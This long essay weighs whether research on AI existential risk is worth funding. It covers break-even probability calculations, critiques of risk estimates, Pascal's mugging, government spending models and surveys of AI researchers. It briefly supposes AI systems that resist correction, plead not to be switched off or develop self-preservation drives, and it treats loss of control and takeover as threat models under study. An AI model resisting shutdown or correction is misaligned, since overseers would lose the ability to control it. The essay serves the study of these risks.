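Atomic power is the best-known case of a far-fetched forecast that came true. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Accounts differ on whether he was speaking only of the means then available or doubted that people would ever manage it.

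Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*, according to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*. He was thinking it over at a traffic light in London when it occurred to him that if an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, and the process would multiply. This process, the nuclear chain reaction, is the basis of the atomic bomb.

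Szilard had read about atomic bombs the year before in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), where they destroy the world's major cities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he regarded the book as mere fiction and did not count it among his inspirations. But the novel had shown him what a chain reaction could lead to, so after applying for a patent on the idea in 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

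Wells took the problem from scientists of his time. In his novel, he names Rutherford among those already discussing how to release atomic energy. His fiction resembled later science partly because he had followed the earlier work, and in such cases the resemblance is no reason to doubt the risk.

Other physicists were slow to take the idea seriously. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a 1939 conversation in which the physicist Enrico Fermi responded to the possibility of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" He explained that he thought it a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. The exchange illustrates Huw Price's argument about high stakes, but it is a poor guide to how often strange ideas turn out to be right, since people remember it because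 the bomb worked. Irving John Good was also a brilliant scientist, but his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by about 1978 was wrong. Even Wells was only partly right, since the war in his novel leads to a world government.

Szilard himself nearly gave up. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. In December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and in March 1939, once they had the equipment, he and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to detect the neutrons it released. The physicists had to count neutrons to settle the question, which neither Rutherford's ridicule nor Wells's novel could have done.

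### Fiction among the researchers

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that speculative thinking influences computer science, the AI industry and the study of existential risk. Novelists such as Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke have inspired several generations of engineers, and some college courses use science fiction to introduce students to AI. Grba thinks this inspiration can make certain concepts look established whether or not they are sound, and crowd out other ideas. Superintelligence is one of his main examples. He writes that in many accounts of it, a reader could replace the word with "magic" or "deity" without losing anything.

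He criticizes the industry's promises as much as its warnings. He objects to executives who talk of AI "solving" climate change or the economy, and thinks visions of a machine-made utopia are also borrowed from science fiction.

If Grba is right, agreement among AI researchers is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who absorbed a conclusion from the same few novels didn't reach it independently. However, he documents the influence of fiction mostly through examples and other critics' work, and doesn't measure how many research projects depend on an idea from fiction. An idea that started in a novel can also pass an independent test later.

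Grba's other main objection is that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check forecasts of it against earlier cases. He concludes that such speculation has no legitimate place in policy. The first chain reaction was also unprecedented, but physicists could measure whether uranium released enough neutrons to make one possible. Researchers can test parts of the AI warning too, but nobody has identified a single measurement that would settle whether it is right, as Szilard had for the chain reaction.

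Grba allows that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want to go further and run real experiments that simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it, and measure how they think and behave. They suspect that scientists have avoided such work because its results are easy to challenge, since people may act differently once the technology is real. Such an experiment could test whether operators would hesitate to switch off a machine that pleaded with them, but it could not test whether anyone will ever build a machine that has to be stopped.

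## Whether an uncertain probability can justify research spending

No experiment can measure the chance that people will one day build such a machine, but a funder only needs to judge whether the chance is high enough to justify the cost of the research.

### The break-even probability

Research on a catastrophe is worth its cost when:

probability of the catastrophe × loss if it happens × fraction of the risk removed > cost of the research

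The left side is the expected value of the research, which is the average benefit over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which the spending makes sense:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × fraction of the risk removed)

Take a programme that costs $1 billion, and a catastrophe that would kill 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. If each life counts as $10 million, the loss is $3.3 quadrillion. The break-even probability then depends on how much of the risk the programme removes:

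| Fraction of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 30% |

The loss is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much to prevent it. The $10 million figure comes from much smaller choices. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, and the extra wages they want for dangerous jobs. Someone who would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values a life at $10 million in this sense. The example involves a similarly small change in risk. If the risk is 5 per cent and research removes a thousandth of it, each person's chance of dying falls by 1 in 20,000. That is worth $500 a person,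 or $165 billion for the whole population.

Arguments about AI risk are mostly about its probability, but the fraction of the risk that a research programme would remove matters just as much, because the rule multiplies the two. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects the programme to remove a millionth of it should not fund it, since the expected benefit is only $330 million. Someone less worried, who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent but expects the programme to remove a thousandth of it, should fund it, since the expected benefit is ten times larger, at $3.3 billion.

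The fraction of the risk removed is also an average. A programme with a 1 per cent chance of finding a method that removes a tenth of the risk removes a thousandth on average, although it would achieve nothing 99 times out of 100. The fraction could also be negative, if the research helped developers build dangerous systems sooner. A programme that passes the test may still be a worse use of $1 billion than another that passes it more easily.

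### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this kind of calculation for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence, and the number would add nothing to that evidence.

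Insurers base their estimates on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. None of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A reliable theory can sometimes replace past cases, as physics partly does for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

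That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects gave 0.38 per cent.

A good record can't show whose judgment to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better, and under another rule about a trillion. A person could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record. Forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to round up, because one of the rules gives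 an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

This is a strong argument against treating any single figure as a measurement, but its authors use it mainly against restrictions on AI development. They hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A research grant limits nobody's freedom in that way, and the same two authors call for more funding for research on AI's risks in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their research priorities differ from those of most people who fear a takeover. For example, they want to know how malicious people actually use AI, and they want researchers with opposed views to work together. They generally advise choosing policies that still help if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

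One reply is that not knowing the probability supports neither side. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader named Englander asked in a comment how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. The inconsistency is real, but it doesn't show that restrictions are wise, and Englander didn't claim that it does.

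A funder that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to spend the money. If a committee believes the $1 billion programme would remove a thousandth of the risk but rejects it as too expensive, it is acting as though the probability were below 0.03 per cent. Both medians from the tournament are more than ten times higher than that, so neither group's median would support the rejection. The committee would have to side with the most skeptical forecasters, some of whom gave figures close to zero.

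The critics could extend their objection to the fraction of the risk that research would remove, which also has no reference class and which hardly anyone has tried to forecast. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method makes today's models misbehave less often. The result is some evidence about the fraction, but a method that works on a model people can correct might fail on one that resists correction. This uncertainty matters more for decisions about research spending than the dispute over whether the risk is 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

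Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that forecasts of AI risk may already assume some safety work. A forecast of asteroid impacts that assumed people would deflect any dangerous asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. Deciding whether to fund a research programme requires an estimate of the risk without it. That is hard to estimate for AI safety work, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers, and it is unclear what AI development without any such work would look like. Forecasters may therefore be assuming different amounts of safety work when they give their probabilities.

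How people combine uncertain estimates also matters. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric average, which treats each tenfold step as equal, is about 0.3 per cent, and seems to describe such an uncertain view more fairly. But the ordinary average is the right one for the break-even rule, because there is an even chance that the programme would be working on a 10 per cent risk. Wide uncertainty therefore tends to strengthen the case for cheap research. Critics have reason to dislike this, because the most alarming possibility dominates the result.

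### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Confident reassurance has a weakness of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw is probably much greater than one in a billion. If X means that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound, then:

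P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Together these add a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. One statistical study of medical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out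 a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State put one such danger below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. The analysis did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the opposite. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw did not mean the machine was dangerous.

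This reasoning, like Huw Price's principle, might seem to forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so holding it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method and find that even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion report would still justify an estimate of about one in ten million.

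The formula counts against confidently dismissing AI risk. Suppose a critic argues that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk of extinction if it is, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent. That is three times the break-even probability for a programme that removes a thousandth of the risk, so the critic has reason to support the research even if the argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound.

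Ord and colleagues recognize that doubt about an argument also lowers extremely high estimates of risk. Suppose an argument gives a 95 per cent chance of extinction if it is sound. A listener who thinks there is a one in five chance that it is sound, and a 2 per cent risk otherwise, should estimate the risk at about 21 per cent. A long argument about future machines has more room for error than a calculation about known particles, so a near-certain estimate based on one should be lowered substantially. This is not a reason to ignore the argument, because even a one in five chance that it is sound leaves a very large risk.

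These inputs are invented, and real ones would also be guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about any attempt to allow for a mistaken model, since a model can't be used to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk is if it is. The formula can show that very small and very large estimates both require extraordinary trust in an argument, but it can't supply a reliable probability of extinction.

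### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving extinction an almost unlimited negative value leads to a similar argument, in which reducing the risk would be everyone's top priority however unlikely extinction was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named a version of the problem that doesn't involve infinities, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal’s mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The money is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then about 100 happy days in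 exchange for one, so he hands over his wallet. The mugger could have promised enough to outweigh any probability Pascal named, however small.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a deadly plague, and that the price of one pint would keep open the only laboratory working on a vaccine. The descendant gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Worse, almost any action has some remote chance of affecting human survival. A person who reasoned this way would have to choose a grocery shop based on which route made them less likely to collide with a diplomat who was on the way to sign a peace treaty.

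If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, removing a thousandth of that risk is worth $165 billion, even counting only people alive today, which is far more than the programme's $1 billion cost. If the chance were one in a trillion, removing the whole risk would be worth about $3,300. About 100 quadrillion lives would then have to be at stake to justify the programme, ten times as many as in Balfour's story. A mugging works only if someone keeps raising the stakes to make up for a tiny probability, so a funder who counts only living people is largely safe from it.

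People also have some practice with probabilities like 5 per cent. They can check whether things they call 5 per cent likely happen about one time in twenty, but nobody can check a one-in-a-trillion estimate that way. The people who worry most about AI do not think the chance of disaster is tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people who work in AI safety gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent for extinction within a decade. Those figures may be far too high, but overestimating a risk is a different mistake from relying on a tiny chance, as Pascal's wager does.

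Even when a catastrophe is likely, the case for funding research also depends on how much the research would reduce the risk. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a case in which God tosses a coin, with a 50 per cent chance of sending everyone to hell, and a stranger promises to save them in exchange for your wallet. The chance that giving up your wallet would make any difference is still tiny. Similarly, if the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a research programme removes a thousandth of it, the programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If it removes only a millionth, the chance is 1 in 20 million.

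Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a chance is at least one in a million. People already take precautions against dangers about that unlikely. Airline pilots practice for an engine failure just after take-off, although engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Most people think this practice is sensible and don't see it as a case of Pascal's mugging.

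The 1 in 20 million chance is below that line, but Lewis shows the problem with ignoring everything below a strict line. He estimates that crossing a road without looking adds roughly an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who dismissed every chance that small would never look, and the danger would add up over a lifetime. Similarly, one scientist among a thousand in the programme might have only a 1 in 20 million chance of making the difference, but their work could still be worth doing as part of the whole. This defence holds only if the programme as a whole reduces the risk.

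### How much governments should spend

Some people argue for large spending because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on that argument, because it could justify raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks to reduce the risk by a minuscule amount, and voters would reject such a policy. They try to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending without that argument.

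They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using mostly Toby Ord's published estimates for each danger, they put the combined risk at 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. The calculation for the United States then has five steps:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years, and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
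2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, and each year's delay reduces its value by 7 per cent, it is worth $646 billion today.

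The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

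Most of the assumptions are cautious, but the first step, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, has little support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the claim more vividly but gives no evidence for it.

The total is also a poor guide to AI spending, because most of the money would go to protection against pandemics. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which have happened before, would justify that part on their own. AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. On the same cautious values, that spending breaks even if it lowers the decade's chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century, or about 1 per cent a decade if spread evenly. The money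 would therefore have to remove roughly a seven-hundredth of the risk, and nobody has measured whether research can do that.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its annual GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

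His model then asks how much of its income a society should spend before a single moment of danger. The main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

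In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk reduces that amount to 8.3 per cent, and counting one future generation raises it to 29.5 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

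The main result fails the break-even rule. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 a person. It would lower each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of all ten. With all ten years included, even the first dollar spent would return less than a dollar of benefit under the main assumptions. Jones still claims in the abstract of the published chapter, based on the same kind of model, that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

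The correction weakens the case for spending trillions but has much less bearing on a modest research programme. In the model, the first $1 billion removes only about 1 part in 80,000 of the risk, a figure derived from a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. At that rate, the programme would break even only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 2.5 per cent. Early research might remove far more of the risk if a few inexpensive ideas turned out to matter most, or less if the problem can't be solved before dangerous systems exist.

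## What AI researchers believe and why the surveys differ

People who can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe can ask those who build AI, and both sides of the dispute claim that these researchers agree with them. Public statements don't settle the matter, because they list only the researchers who chose to sign. Surveys also reach those who disagree, but few ask the same question, so researchers can seem alarmed in one survey and calm in another.

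### Two readings of a 2016 poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He titled his article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

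The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that experts were in fact worried, and that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have counted toward his 92.5 per cent. In the same poll, three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Etzioni's conclusion depends on the assumption that a distant danger is no threat. Andrew Ng makes the same assumption when he compares worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Etzioni's poll doesn't show that the fellows were worried either, because nobody asked them how dangerous superintelligence would be.

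### Extinction as a percentage

Later surveys included direct questions about the danger. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six of the field's top conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly all respondents answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming that such machines would exist one day, they divided a probability of 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Most also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

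| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline, was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. A few very high estimates can produce such a gap. If eight people out of ten say 5 per cent and two say 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16 per cent.

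Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was higher among people asked about control, the same pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found with floods and earthquakes. The difference between the groups is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 per cent. The share giving at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent among those asked about AI in general and 51 per cent among those asked about control.

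In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. The survey defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing any potential risk from AI, not only catastrophes. Few respondents seem to have dismissed the danger altogether, yet 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

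### The one greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey ran in June and July 2024 among people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included a written answer to this question, and sorted the answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of answers, and alignment and control for 4.0 per cent. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and lost jobs (7.1 per cent) were all more common.

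Some respondents brought up science fiction themselves. One complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or *The Terminator*'s Skynet, but worried about how people would use much stupider systems.

These surveys were reported in opposite ways. The Washington Examiner covered the 2023 survey under the headline *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the London team, answered, "Our survey suggests not".

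A survey that asks how likely AI is to cause extinction and one that asks what worries researchers most can seem to disagree even if the same people answer both. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and think AI is almost certain to spread misinformation. All 100 might name misinformation as their greatest worry. The median probability of extinction would then be 5 per cent, though none of them would have named extinction.

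The 2023 survey shows the same pattern within a single group. Respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86 per cent said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern. The two surveys also found similar optimism. In the London survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent.

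The 3.4 per cent figure also depends on how the London team categorised the answers. The team put answers about disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety in separate categories. Adding these to the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control gives 12 per cent. That is an upper limit, because one answer could belong to up to three categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Even so, the survey supports O'Donovan and colleagues' view that extinction is not the profession's main worry. It can't show how many researchers take extinction seriously as one worry among several, because the question asked for only one.

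### Whether the wording produced the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society whose fellows Etzioni polled, objected that the 2023 survey's wording promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are.

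One concern about the wording is the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who sees only an even chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the risk by that route at only 2.5 per cent. But the three extinction questions contained no such instruction, and their medians were no lower, though respondents may have kept the assumption in mind anyway.

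To address the general worry about wording, Grace and colleagues gave random groups different versions of many questions, so that anyone could see how much the wording mattered. The four questions about the worst outcomes produced similar answers, but answers to some other questions varied with the wording. Researchers who estimated when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those who estimated its chance by fixed dates implied 34 years. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

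Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect among college graduates who were not AI experts. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers, and note that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates. But comparing several questions can't rule out this effect if none of them includes the odds of other unlikely events. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a poor measurement of the risk, though it is decent evidence that many researchers don't find the idea absurd.

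The forecasts about progress have also proved inaccurate. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by 2026 it had already solved several such problems. This error is weak evidence of whether they overestimated or underestimated the danger, which depends on control as well as ability.

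### Who answers

Only 15 per cent of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and the London survey's response rate was 7.6 per cent. Low response rates exaggerate concern if worried people are more likely to reply. In the extreme case, where nobody who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 38.

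The real error is probably much smaller. Grace and colleagues paid participants, told them little about the subject beforehand and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not dominated by advocates. The London team offered no payment and accepts that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

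Who is invited to take a survey can matter more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of the participants in a forecasting survey gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. Epoch AI describes them as roughly junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors from two leading conferences, in which the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was only 2 per cent.

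These surveys also count against the claim that wealthy donors are the main source of the concern. Most AI researchers don't work for donor-funded safety institutes, yet 58 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. However, two donors to AI safety, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the 2023 survey, and donors may have made the idea more familiar to researchers they never funded.

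### Familiarity with the arguments

People who worry about AI often suspect that the doubters don't know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew various terms, including instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself. Twenty-one per cent knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

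People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The square of that figure shows that familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

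Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This may be true, but familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who already found the danger plausible were more likely to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who know the safety terms from their work. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, while the academics' was 3.27. Even a small group that differs this much can produce much of a weak correlation.

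Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate the two explanations. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated their agreement with nine statements before and after. Three texts were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. This is only weak evidence against ignorance as the main obstacle, because a reading of less than five minutes conveys little of the research, and only 87 people, about 22 for each text, reached the last part of the survey.

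Two of Field's other results don't fit the ignorance explanation well. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted the main idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, but arguing that ignorance of engineering explains their fear would be as weak as arguing that ignorance explains the doubters' views. A better test would randomly allocate places on a course about AI risk and, a year later, compare the views of students who got a place with those of students who didn't.

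Doubt and concern also overlap more than the two camps suggest. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. On Huw Price's view, people can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want scientists to study it.

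### Laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves AI, a process Irving John Good described in the 1960s. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

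The interviews are a poor guide to the profession as a whole. The interviewers approached 182 people, found several of them through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The difference between workplaces is more useful. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said they discussed it regularly with colleagues. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and some had hardly considered the subject.

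One participant's explanation was that people inside the companies had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so some company researchers may have held their beliefs before they joined. Skeptics added that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. A doctoral student said that academics who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. The company researcher's remark is secondhand, but the student's is close to what Price means by a reputation trap. If the fear is common, academics' public silence is weak evidence of what they believe, and anonymous surveys are a better guide.

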